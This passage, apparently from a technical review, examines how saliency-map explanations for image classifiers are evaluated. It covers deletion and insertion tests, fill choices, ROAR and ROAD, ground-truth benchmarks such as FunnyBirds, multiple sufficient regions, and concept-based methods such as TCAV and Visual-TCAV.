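Deletion and insertion also measure different things. Take a classifier that gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 if the head or the body is visible, and 0.1 otherwise. The best possible map ranks the head and body above the grass. Deleting the head alone doesn't change the probability, so the deletion curve runs 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and its area is 0.50. The insertion curve rises to 0.9 at the first step and has an area of 0.77. A map does well on deletion if the pixels it ranks highest are necessary for the prediction, and on insertion if they are sufficient. The *User guidelines* for Quantus, a library of evaluation software, point out that most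 tests based on altering images ignore such interactions between features.

Researchers often combine the two tests into a single score by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, as in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) and *Learn to Rank* (2026). The combined score hides which of the two tests a method does well on. Both papers are also about methods that optimise for such tests, so good scores are weaker evidence for these methods than for Grad-CAM. *Learn to Rank* addresses this by reporting further measures. One removes the lowest-ranked regions first and tracks the network's accuracy, which should stay high for as long as possible.

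### Nothing counts as a blank

A photograph with a grey rectangle over the dog's head is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything in the training data. If the "dog" score drops, the network may have lost the evidence it used, or it may be reacting to the rectangle. The fill (here, grey) can also raise a class's score by itself. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that most of the fills they tried led networks to confidently predict a class even when the image consisted entirely of fill.

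In deletion tests of more than 15 explanation methods on a ResNet50, the ranking of the methods changed markedly with the fill that replaced the deleted pixels. The tests were run over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 fills, including black, the average colour, shuffled pixels and several kinds of noise.

The same thing happens in a simple linear model. Suppose the score is 3x₁ + x₂, with pixel values x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.9. Setting a pixel to zero lowers the score by 0.3 for the first and 0.9 for the second, so the second looks more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the score by an average of 1.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the first looks more important. Both rankings are valid because the two tests define "removing" a pixel differently. Setting pixels to zero favours methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel value, while adding noise favours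 plain gradients. Picard and colleagues prove that the optimal methods differ in this way for linear models in general.

Insertion rankings were much more stable, but that is no reason to prefer them. About 80% of the insertion score came from images that were far from the training data, as measured by the network's internal representations. The test starts with an image made entirely of fill, so any map that quickly restores something the network recognises scores well. Most of the deletion score comes from the early steps, while the image still looks fairly normal.

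More realistic fills don't fully solve the problem. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them, and a faithful map highlights the snow. A generative model will probably fill the removed area with more snow, so the classifier's score stays high and the correct map fails the test. Picard and colleagues propose using a fill image that brings the inputs to the network's last layer close to zero. This image removed more information than existing fills for a given departure from the training data. But it must be computed separately for each network, and the optimisation may not find the best one.

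### Retraining and better filling

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues tried another solution, called ROAR (remove and retrain). They make a saliency map for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with a fixed value, train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy. Because the new network is trained on images with replaced pixels, the replacements themselves should no longer disrupt its predictions. If it still classifies well, it needed little of the information in the original pixels that were replaced. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), several methods did about as well as random rankings on this test.

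Because ROAR retrains the network, however, it tests whether the highlighted pixels hold information that the rest of the picture lacks, rather than whether the original network uses them. Suppose the original network recognises dogs by the lawn, and the map correctly highlights the lawn. ROAR removes the lawn, the new network learns to recognise the dogs themselves, and accuracy stays high. The map then fails the test even though it was right about the original network. ROAR is therefore more useful for studying a dataset than for auditing a finished classifier.

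The shape of the holes can also reveal the class. If a method always highlights the whole ball, removing those pixels leaves a round hole, and the new network can learn that round holes mean "ball". ROAD (remove and debias), which Yao Rong and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes the holes harder to see by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and a little noise. It needs no retraining, which makes it more practical than ROAR for most users. Like Alibi's average-colour fill, ROAD still leaves a lawn's green visible.

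### Fill, patch size and class in a breast MRI test

Poolpol and colleagues show how much these choices matter on one medical task. They trained a transformer to sort breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant", then applied seven explanation methods to 116 test scans. They tried three fills and attention masking, which drops a patch from the transformer's computation. The "black" and "white" fills were far outside the scans' brightness range. The table gives deletion areas (lower is better) for some of the methods. Gradient attention rollout is a version of attention rollout that uses gradients to produce a map for one class.

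| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With the black fill, every method scored about the same as a random order. All the scores were close to one third, the probability each class would get if the network split it equally among the three. The first few black patches probably disrupted the network so badly that the order no longer mattered. With attention masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.176 better than the random order, a difference far larger than the uncertainty in either score.

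In Poolpol and colleagues' results, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout took the top two places with every fill, and the differences between them were well within the margin of error. This supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the fill. The fill had a bigger effect on whether the test could distinguish a good map from a random one.

HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM here, although Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM is faithful for certain convolutional networks. Their proof doesn't cover transformers. It also concerns which locations contribute to the score, whereas a deletion test measures how the score changes when those locations are removed.

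The choice of class also affected the results. Attention rollout gives one map per image, while Grad-CAM gives one for each class. For a fairer comparison, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients. The deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than attention rollout's 0.413 and barely better than random. Much of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from targeting a single class. This helps someone who wants to explain that class, but it doesn't show that Grad-CAM is better in general at tracking how the network uses the image. A tester also has to choose between explaining the predicted class and the correct one, which often differed here because the network was right only 57% of the time.

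They also list patch size as a choice, but did not vary it. Removing the top 2% of single pixels may leave hundreds of tiny holes in a dog that is still easy to recognise, while removing the same area in large patches can erase its whole face. Large patches therefore suit coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's, and a comparison between coarse and finely detailed maps should use more than one patch size.

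Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, found that researchers calculated such scores inconsistently and that the resulting rankings could be untrustworthy. Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, conclude that existing tests don't compare saliency methods fairly or meaningfully, because each test makes its own hidden assumptions. They also argue that the maps reveal too little about a network's accuracy, how its classes relate, and what happens when the image changes. The criticism of the tests is strong for rankings in which methods differ by a few hundredths, but weaker for a result like the wafer transformer's, where the map's order gave less than half the area of a random order.

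### Why hitting the object is not enough

The pointing game leaves the image intact and counts a hit if the brightest point of the saliency map falls inside the region an annotator marked as the object. Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call it "extremely loose", since a single pixel decides the result. If a dog fills 60% of the photograph, a random point scores a hit 60% of the time. A stricter version measures how much the highlighted region overlaps with the object.

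The main problem remains under stricter overlap measures, because a faithful map can still score badly when the model uses pixels outside the object. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) gives the example of a network that detects baseball bats but may have learned to rely on a batter and a glove instead. A faithful map would then highlight the batter and the glove, and would fail the pointing game.

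The pointing game therefore measures plausibility, and it fails in the cases where people most need an explanation. It can fail even when the network is accurate, because a network can be accurate for the wrong reason. Overlap between the map and the object is evidence of faithfulness only if someone has established, without using the map, that the network relies on the object.

### Tasks with a known answer

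Kim and colleagues created such cases by controlling the training data. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels, with a black background and up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. The possible combinations give 12 groups of images. They labeled the images by a rule and trained a network to predict the labels. Because images from different groups can differ in a single object, they could check which objects changed the network's prediction. Accuracy was at least 90% in every group and usually close to 100%.

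They used seven rules. The two simple ones depend on only one object, for instance "1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0". The five complex ones depend on several objects. One of them gives 1 if both boxes are present and 0 if only the large box is. If the large box is absent, the result depends on the letter.

To score a map, they calculated what share of its total value fell on the relevant objects and counted more than half as a success. This method detects errors that overlap can miss. In their example, a map gives every pixel of the relevant object a value of 1 and every pixel of a smaller, irrelevant object 0.8. Overlap counts only the brightest pixels, so it gives the map a perfect score of 1. The relevant object's share of the total value is 0.75, and the irrelevant object's is 0.24.

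On the simple rules, most of the ten methods, including integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, averaged above 0.5. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and the related DeConvNet did not. Every method did worse on the complex rules. Integrated gradients and two other families of methods only just reached an average of 0.5, and Grad-CAM fell further. Only one method succeeded in every group of images for a complex rule, and it did so for just one such rule.

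Under the rule above, an image with the large box and the letter B, but no small box, gets a 0 because of the large box. Most methods highlighted the letter instead, and 13 of the 15 methods and variants did worst on images of this kind. Maps also became less focused as more objects appeared in the image, even when the rule was simple and the extra objects were irrelevant. Integrated gradients highlighted nearly everything in the image under all seven rules, so a viewer could not have worked out the rule from its maps.

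The black background may have made integrated gradients look better than it is, because the method assigns black pixels zero attribution when its baseline is black. Plain gradients don't have this advantage, which probably explains part of their poor result. When Kim and colleagues put the objects on photographs of baseball stadiums, every method scored far below 0.5 in its worst group, even with the simple rules.

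The test cannot properly assess an explanation when the label is 0 because the small box is missing. The network then relies on an absence, so there is nothing in the picture to highlight. Newer benchmarks define whole classes as logical combinations of concepts.

### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth designed *FunnyBirds* (2023) so that parts of an object could be removed without making the image look unnatural. They generated 50,500 cartoon images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The software can redraw the same bird without its beak, leaving no grey hole. They also removed random parts from birds in half of the training images, so that a test image of a bird without a beak would resemble images the networks were trained on.

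Three scores, each from 0 to 1, summarise a method's performance.

- **Completeness** measures whether the highlighted parts are enough for the prediction, whether removing them changes it, and whether the map leaves out irrelevant parts.
- **Correctness** compares the map's ranking of the parts with how far the class score falls when each part disappears. A score of 0.5 means no relation.
- **Contrastivity** measures whether maps for two different classes highlight the parts that belong to each. Guessing would give about 0.5.

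| Network | Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| VGG16 | Integrated gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| ViT-B/16 | Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| ViT-B/16 | Integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
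| ViT-B/16 | Chefer LRP | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| BagNet | Built-in map | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

BagNet did best. It classifies an image by adding up evidence from small patches, so its map is nearly the computation itself, but it can't explain an existing network. Chefer LRP, designed for transformers, shared second place with Grad-CAM on VGG16. Integrated gradients was the most consistent of the methods that work on all three ordinary networks. Retraining a network moved the mean by up to 0.039, so 0.86 is meaningfully higher than 0.69 but not than 0.85.

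Grad-CAM did well on VGG16 but worse on ResNet-50 and the transformer. On the transformer, its maps for different classes distinguished the classes' parts no better than chance. The drop on ResNet-50 is surprising, because Grad-CAM divides the class score exactly among the cells of that network's last layer. Hesse and colleagues suggest that coarse maps work poorly for the birds' small parts.

Every method was weak on correctness. The maps were better at identifying the parts that mattered than at identifying which of those mattered most. The correctness score of 0.55 on ResNet-50 corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.10 between the map and the true effects of the parts. The highest score in the study, 0.79 for RISE on the transformer, corresponds to a correlation of 0.58.

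LIME's published mean of about 0.30 is misleading because two undefined scores were entered as zero. Its completeness was between 0.86 and 0.91, but Hesse and colleagues treated its output as an on-off mask, for which the other two scores are undefined. They could have used the weight that LIME computes for every superpixel.

### Do the results carry over to photographs?

Results from cartoon birds and white boxes may not apply to networks trained on photographs. Hesse and colleagues accept that their images don't fully represent natural ones and recommend testing on both. They tried realistic backgrounds and textured parts and found little change, but Kim and colleagues found that stadium backgrounds made the results worse, and they regard their scores as a rough upper limit on what to expect from harder images.

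That argument is stronger for failures than for successes. A method that can't find one of three boxes deserves little trust on a street scene, unless something peculiar to the boxes caused the failure. But a method can find the right box and still fail on fur, shadows and clutter. The FunnyBirds networks, unlike ordinary classifiers, were also trained on birds with missing parts.

The known answer can itself be wrong. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, label images with a formula that gives each kind of shape a fixed weight, such as 0.55 for one and 0.27 for another. They assume that an accurate network has learned these weights, and they check this by comparing the weights with LIME's explanations. Using the dataset to test LIME would then be circular. A safer check would be to change one shape at a time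 and record the network's output.

Mosaics are a compromise between cartoons and ordinary photographs. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) arrange four photographs in a square, two of them from the target class, and measure what share of the saliency map's positive values falls on those two. A uniform map would score 0.5. The photographs are real, but the test depends on the assumption that the other two contain no evidence for the target class. This may be false if, for example, a photograph of a cat and one of a sports car both show a driveway.

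In the 2026 removal tests on real images, no method always worked. Maps were no better than chance on the wafer DenseNet121 but clearly better than chance on the wafer and breast MRI transformers. The result for one network is therefore a poor guide to another, so it is worth running the test on the classifier in question.

### A procedure

1. Choose the class before looking at any maps, normally the one the network predicted. Use a few hundred images if possible, including some that the network gets wrong.
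2. Run the deletion test first. For a convolutional network, fill the holes from neighbouring pixels as ROAD does. For a transformer, use attention masking if the software allows it. Repeat the test with a second fill and a second patch size.
3. Run the insertion test as well, but keep its result separate.
4. Run the same tests on control maps. A random map shows what removal does regardless of order, and it should use the same patches as the real map, because scattered pixels and solid blocks damage a picture differently. An edge detector shows how far one can get by outlining objects without consulting the network. The Grad-CAM map of a different photograph is another useful control, since it has the right smoothness but the wrong content.
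5. If retraining is possible, plant a known answer. Train a copy of the network on images in which a small marker predicts the label, confirm that removing the marker changes the prediction, and check whether the map finds it. This tests the method on that type of network, not the original network's reasons.

An anchor does not rank its superpixels, so it has no deletion curve. The equivalent test keeps the anchor's superpixels, replaces the rest with a fill not used in the anchor search, and counts how often the classifier's label stays the same. Random sets with the same number of superpixels are the control. Hiding only the anchor then shows whether it is necessary for the label as well as sufficient.

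A report should give the method and layer, the class, the fill, the patch size, the number of images and the network's accuracy. The key result is the difference between the map and each control on the same images, with a confidence interval. An average can hide large differences between images, so the report should also give the share of images on which the map beat the controls. If the map does better than the controls with one fill and worse with another, the report should include both results.

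## Checking whether an explanation has missed a concept

A saliency map can mark only pixels that the classifier uses and still omit others that matter just as much. In a photograph of two dogs, it may mark only one. It may mark a dog's head when the body alone would also have been enough for "dog". Or it may mark a golf ball without showing whether the classifier responded to the dimples or the round outline, because the two overlap. An insertion test can miss these gaps, because if restoring the head alone returns the probability of "dog" to its original value, a map that omits the body still gets an excellent score.

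### When either the head or the body is enough

Suppose a classifier labels an image "dog" if the head or the body is visible. The rules {head} and {body} both have a precision of 1 and the same coverage, so Anchors' selection criteria don't favor either, and it returns only one. If it returns {head}, the rule is true, but a reader would probably expect the classifier to fail on a dog whose head is behind a tree, even though it would still recognize the dog from its body.

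Gradients leave out the body for a different reason. Suppose the head provides evidence of 3, the body provides evidence of 2, and the class score is the larger of the two, so y = max(3, 2) = 3. A small increase in the head's value raises the score by the same amount, but a small increase in the body's value doesn't change it, so the gradient is 1 for the head and 0 for the body. If separate feature maps respond to the two parts, Grad-CAM gives the body's map a weight of zero. Integrated gradients also gives the body no credit. As t goes from 0 to 1 on the path from an all-zero baseline, the head's value is 3t and the body's is 2t, so the head's is always larger after the start and the head receives all 3 points. Real networks contain many steps like this. For instance, the pooling layers in VGG-16 pass on only the largest of four neighbouring values.

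Covering one part at a time also misses the body. The score falls to 2 when the head is covered but stays at 3 when the body is covered, so the body looks irrelevant. Only covering both shows that the classifier also uses the body as evidence for "dog".

LIME does mark both parts, but if every altered copy counts equally, it gives each part 0.5, the same as for the classifier that requires both. Only the constant differs, at 0.25 for "or" and −0.25 for "and". *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) points out that LIME's scores leave out this constant and depend on how the method weights the copies. Suppose a copy with one part hidden counts half as much as the original, and a copy with both hidden counts a quarter as much. Each part then gets 1/3 under "or" and 2/3 under "and". The scores now differ between the two classifiers, but the two parts still score equally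 within each one, so the heat maps look the same after rescaling.

### Photographs with several sufficient regions

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, measured how often this happens in photographs. They divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into a grid of 49 patches and blacked out all but a few. They counted a region as sufficient if the network VGG kept at least 90% of its original confidence and no smaller part of the region reached that level. Their widest search kept 15 candidate regions at a time and extended each by one patch per step.

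About 80% of the images had a sufficient region of at most ten patches, which is a fifth of the picture. Regions of that size taken from Grad-CAM maps were sufficient for only about half of the images. The table shows how many distinct regions the search found per image.

| Number of regions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patches in common | 79% | 15% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| At most one patch in common | 59% | 16% | 8% | 5% | 2% |

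By the stricter count, about 18% of the images had more than one sufficient region. The same paper reports an average of 1.87 regions and a most common number of two, but these figures can't be right if 79% of the images have just one, which puts the average near 1.2. Images therefore usually have one sufficient region for this network, but nearly one in five has another that a single explanation would miss.

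The true share may be higher because the search is guided by a heat map and may never try a region that the map ranks low. It starts from the highest-ranked patches and at each step tries only the 15 highest-ranked ones that remain. The result also depends on how the hidden patches are filled. When Shitole and colleagues blurred them instead of blacking them out, regions of a given size were enough for more images.

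Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, ran a similar search on 13 networks and 5,000 ImageNet images. Their totals are higher because they also counted overlapping regions. The average ranged from 6.8 regions per image for ResNet50 to 12.6 for LeViT-256, a transformer trained to imitate a convolutional network. They then removed patches one by one from each region and counted the smaller combinations that still gave at least half the original confidence. They found about 250 per image for LeViT-256, 300 for ResNet50 and 7,300 for the transformer Swin_t.

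LeViT-256 therefore behaves much like the head-or-body classifier. It accepts many small regions but loses confidence quickly when one of them loses a patch, so an explanation that shows only one region may miss a dozen others. Swin_t adds up evidence from more of the picture and loses confidence gradually, so the edge of its region depends heavily on the 90% cut-off. Jiang and colleagues describe convolutional networks in general as closer to the "or" pattern, but the two oldest ones they tested, ResNet50 and VGG19, had the fewest regions of all.

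### A stricter definition and a wider search

Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, object to the 90% rule. If the classifier's confidence in its label for the whole photograph is modest, a region can reach 90% of that confidence while another class scores higher. Their tool, MULTEX, uses Kelly and Chockler's definition of a sufficient set, which requires the original top label but no particular confidence.

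MULTEX first ranks pixels by responsibility, a measure from the theory of causation. A pixel's responsibility is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest set containing it that changes the label when the whole set is hidden, but not when any of its pixels is left visible. If we treat the head and the body as one unit each, both have a responsibility of 1/2 in the head-or-body classifier, because both must be hidden to change the label. In the classifier that requires both parts, each has a responsibility of 1. The measure therefore distinguishes "or" from "and", but computing it exactly is intractable for real images, so MULTEX only approximates it.

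MULTEX then runs several searches. Each one uncovers a circle at a random place in the image and widens it if the classifier doesn't give the right label. If that fails, MULTEX moves the circle towards pixels with higher responsibility. Once a circle gives the right label, MULTEX keeps only the pixels needed for that label, adding them in order of responsibility. It then discards regions that overlap too much. Unlike the search by Shitole and colleagues, MULTEX doesn't need access to gradients and isn't restricted to a grid.

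The table compares the two tools on ResNet50. Both had to find non-overlapping regions that keep at least 90% of the original confidence, and MULTEX's regions also had to keep the top label.

| Images | Number of images | Two or more regions, MULTEX | Two or more regions, attention graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet sample | 3,923 | 48% | 30% |
| Pascal VOC | 1,449 | 36% | 21% |
| ECSSD | 1,000 | 45% | 27% |

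MULTEX found a second region more often than the older search, even under the stricter definition, and its regions were smaller, at about 8% of the image compared with 14%. Chockler and colleagues proposed MULTEX, but anyone can easily check the counts by running the classifier on the regions. The older search found more images with at least five regions, however (84 compared with 31 in the ImageNet sample). About 94% of its explanations there were for the top label.

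The number of explanations found for an image depends more on how an explanation is defined than on which tool is used. When Chockler and colleagues dropped the confidence requirement and asked only for the right top label, the share of ImageNet images with two or more regions rose from 48% to 92%. Any claim that an image has "two explanations" should therefore state the confidence that the regions had to reach.

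No search is guaranteed to find every sufficient region, because there can be too many. Chockler and colleagues give the example of an all-green picture and a classifier that only checks whether at least half of the pixels are green. Any half of the picture is then a sufficient region, so dividing it into just 49 patches would give about 63 trillion of them.

Their example of a tennis player shows why it helps to look for more than one region. ResNet50 classified the photograph as "racket", and MULTEX found three sufficient regions. Two contained part of the racket and had a confidence of about 0.23 each. The third was part of the player's shorts and had a confidence of 0.25. Someone who saw only one of the racket regions would have had no reason to suspect a problem. The shorts are sufficient only when the rest of the picture is masked, so this doesn't prove that they influenced the original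 prediction. A good next test would be to run the classifier on photographs of people in tennis shorts with no racket.

### Do people understand several regions better than one map?

Shitole and colleagues display their results as a structured attention graph. It starts with up to three sufficient regions, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Below each one, it shows the same region with one patch removed, then with another removed, along with the classifier's confidence each time. For the head-or-body classifier, the graph would start with the head and the body as separate regions.

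A user study of the graphs divided 60 engineering students at random into three groups. Each student saw ten photographs, each with two new versions that had different parts covered, and had to pick the version that the classifier would assign to the original class with higher confidence. Guessing would give an average of 5 out of 10. Students with the graphs averaged 8.6, those with Grad-CAM maps averaged 5.3, and those with maps from I-GOS, which optimises a mask over the image, averaged 5.4.

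The result is impressive, but the task suits the graphs. They show the classifier's confidence on many partly covered versions of the photograph, and the questions were about other partly covered versions of the same photograph. Students could also click on an answer to highlight the matching parts of the graph. Another 40 students tried reduced versions. Without the clicking, scores fell significantly but were still better than with either heat map. Scores also fell significantly when students saw only the sufficient regions, which is close to seeing several anchors at once. People seem to need to see what happens when part of a region is covered, as well as which regions are enough. The study doesn't show whether the graphs help people predict the label of a different photograph.

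### Classes defined by AND, OR and XOR

With an ordinary network, nobody knows the full list of concepts that an explanation should contain. Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, avoided this problem by setting every weight of a small convolutional network by hand. Its pictures are three-by-three grids of small patterns, which serve as concepts. For two inputs a and b between 0 and 1, the network computes

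OR = min(1, a + b), AND = max(0, a + b − 1), NOT a = 1 − a.

These steps define both the concepts and the classes. Some concepts can be made from either of two arrangements of smaller parts. One class requires the same concept in two places. Another requires it in exactly one of those places, which is an exclusive or (XOR). A third requires it to be missing from four places.

Each of 14 explanation methods received a score from 0 to 1. Half of the score depends on how close the map's values are to the correct ones on the pixels that matter, and half on how much of the map's total falls on those pixels. The table shows some of the results. The scores in the last column also depend on whether the map correctly shows which pixels count for the class and which count against it.

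| Method | Score, signs ignored | Score, signs included |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Gradient times pixel value | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Plain gradients | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 0.46 |

Even the methods with high scores left out concepts. For the XOR class, Brandt and colleagues argue that a correct map should mark both the concept that is present and the empty place where a second concept would have changed the answer. Only three methods did so even partly, including LIME, despite its low score, but not integrated gradients. For the class that requires a concept to be missing, no method gave a fully correct map. The unit that would detect the concept is inactive, and many gradient methods pass nothing back through an inactive unit.

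Grad-CAM had the opposite problem of marking too much. It gives each feature map a single weight, so when the concept also appeared in irrelevant places, Grad-CAM marked every copy.

The large gap between integrated gradients and Grad-CAM is partly due to the scoring. For concepts that count in favour of a class, the correct answers involve multiplying by the pixel values, which is close to what integrated gradients does with a black baseline. Brandt and colleagues also note that darkening pixels suits classes that require a concept to be present. Grad-CAM's maps are too coarse to closely match an answer calculated for each pixel. The failures on XOR and on missing concepts are more informative than the ranking because they follow from how the methods work.

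### Several objects in one photograph

If a picture shows two dogs and the map marks only one, the other may have been irrelevant to the score, or the method may have missed it. Kumar, Sehgal and colleagues (2020), in *MACE*, list poor localisation of several objects of the same class among Grad-CAM's drawbacks. This weakness also motivated Grad-CAM++. But Grad-CAM can also mark too many objects, as it did in the benchmark with hand-set weights, so the number of bright spots in its map is a poor guide to how many objects contributed to the score.

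Methods that search for small sufficient regions can explain each object separately. In *EXP-CAM* (2025), the method produced a separate explanation for each otter in a photograph of several. For a photograph of one otter, the explanation covered about 2% of the pixels, mostly the face and fur. These two examples show that the approach can work, but not how often it does.

Cian, van Gemert and Lengyel (2020), in *Evaluating the performance of the LIME and Grad-CAM explanation methods*, compared the two methods on a network they had trained on about 1,600 photographs of LEGO bricks. Each photograph showed 1 to 10 bricks from a box with 85 types, and the network had to identify every type present. For the type the network was most confident about, Grad-CAM sometimes marked one brick precisely, sometimes all the bricks together, and sometimes the background. The LIME explanations, which showed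 the 40 superpixels with the largest positive weights, seemed less informative to Cian and colleagues.

A map that marks every brick may accurately reflect a poor network. This network was right on 84.7% of its yes-or-no decisions about brick types. Always answering "absent" would be right at least 88% of the time, since at most 10 of the 85 types appear in a picture. The comparison is a little unfair, because Cian and colleagues deliberately trained the network to avoid missing bricks. But the network's feature maps also tended to respond to all the bricks with similar strength, which supports the view that the network itself couldn't distinguish between them.

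In a survey, ten people each compared ten pairs of maps and chose the map in each pair that made them trust the network more. On average, 80% chose Grad-CAM. The participants didn't know what the network had predicted, so they couldn't judge whether a map marked the right brick, only how convincing it looked. Cian and colleagues call their evaluation qualitative and not formal. They recommend using both methods together, but they didn't measure how often either one missed a brick.

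### Two concepts in the same place

A finer heat map can't separate a golf ball's dimples from its round shape, because the two concepts cover the same pixels. Kumar and colleagues describe a similar problem with whole animals. In their examples, heat maps marked nearly all of a wolf, and the maps for "wolf" and for the runner-up "fox" looked almost the same.

Concept-based methods give each concept its own score. In TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, the user collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by the activity they produce inside the network, which gives a direction for "more striped". The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra", so it describes the class as a whole rather than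 a single photograph. It doesn't measure the size of the effect, so grass and dimples could get the same TCAV score for "golf ball" even if one matters far more.

De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, extend the idea to single photographs in three steps.

1. For each feature map k, take its average activity on the concept pictures and subtract its average on the random ones. The result, pₖ, shows how strongly that feature map responds to the concept.
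2. Compute a concept map, C(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ pₖ Aₖ(i, j)). This is the Grad-CAM formula with pₖ in place of the average gradient, so it shows where the network detects the concept, whatever the class.
3. Use integrated gradients to divide the class score among the cells of the feature maps. Add up the positive shares, counting each one more if its feature map responds to the concept and its cell is bright in the concept map.

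A concept's total is its contribution to the class. Dimples and roundness can have nearly identical concept maps but very different totals. In one example, a ResNet50V2 mistook an ox for a dalmatian, and the method attributed more than half of the "dalmatian" score to the concept "spotted".

### What the test of Visual-TCAV measured

To test the method, De Santis and colleagues trained networks to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras. They used five training sets, in which none, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the pictures carried a coloured square with a letter that indicated the class. Tests on pictures with the wrong letters confirmed that a network trained without letters relied on the cucumber or taxi itself, while one trained with letters on every picture relied on the letter.

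They then used three methods to explain how both networks classified 60 cucumber and taxi pictures, which gave 120 explanations per method. They used a language model, GPT-5, instead of a person to judge whether the object or the letter seemed more important to the network. An answer of "don't know" counted as wrong.

| Method | Correct | Don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Visual-TCAV | 98.33% | 0.83% |
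| Grad-CAM | 71.67% | 15.00% |
| Integrated gradients | 65.83% | 0.00% |

De Santis and colleagues proposed the winning method, Visual-TCAV, and gave the judge, GPT-5, much more information for it than for the other methods. For Visual-TCAV, GPT-5 saw separate maps for the object and the letter, how much each contributed to the class, and example pictures of each concept. For the other methods, it saw a single heat map. When GPT-5 gave an answer for Grad-CAM, it was right about 84% of the time, so part of the gap comes from unclear maps rather than misleading ones.

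The test also doesn't cover the golf ball problem. The letter sits in its own square, so a good heat map could in principle separate it from a taxi. The high score shows that Visual-TCAV conveys the importance of two named concepts very clearly to this judge, but not how well it separates concepts that occupy the same pixels.

Better evidence comes from an experiment on larger networks that removed a concept's direction from the feature maps and recorded the class score. On ResNet50V2, restoring the concepts that Visual-TCAV ranked first raised the score by 4.23 on average, compared with 0.49 for those ranked second and 0.02 for those ranked third. The ranking therefore predicts what happens when the network loses these directions. But the same example pictures define the concept in both the ranking and the removal, so the experiment can't show that a direction labelled "dimples" represents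 only dimples.

The comparison with heat maps left out zebras because the network trained with letters on every picture did not use the zebra's "Z". Instead, it classified any picture without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the "Z" a contribution of almost zero, and the heat maps did not single it out either. But no highlight on the zebra picture could show that the classification depended on the absence of the other two letters.

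### Weaknesses of concept-based methods

A concept-based method can only score the concepts that someone gives it. If the user tests dimples and roundness but the network relies on the grass, both scores may be low and neither will show that the grass matters. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show whether a list of concepts is complete. The concepts' contributions also don't add up to a total, because concepts such as "car" and "wheel" overlap. The team has tested the method only on convolutional networks.

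Other methods, such as CRAFT and MACE, find concepts without being given a list. MACE learns up to ten concept maps per class and estimates how much each one contributes. For the wolf picture, only one of the concepts it found, the legs, counted in favour of "fox". But De Santis and colleagues point out that automatic methods often fail to extract concepts that matter.

The choice of example pictures can affect the explanation as much as the network does. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained the same scene classifier using two collections of labelled pictures, ADE20k and Pascal. With ADE20k, the main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. Of 123 units inside the network, 60 received very different labels from the two collections. One was labelled "pool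 table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The two collections also gave different TCAV directions for the same concept, with an average similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using example pictures that resemble the network's training data.

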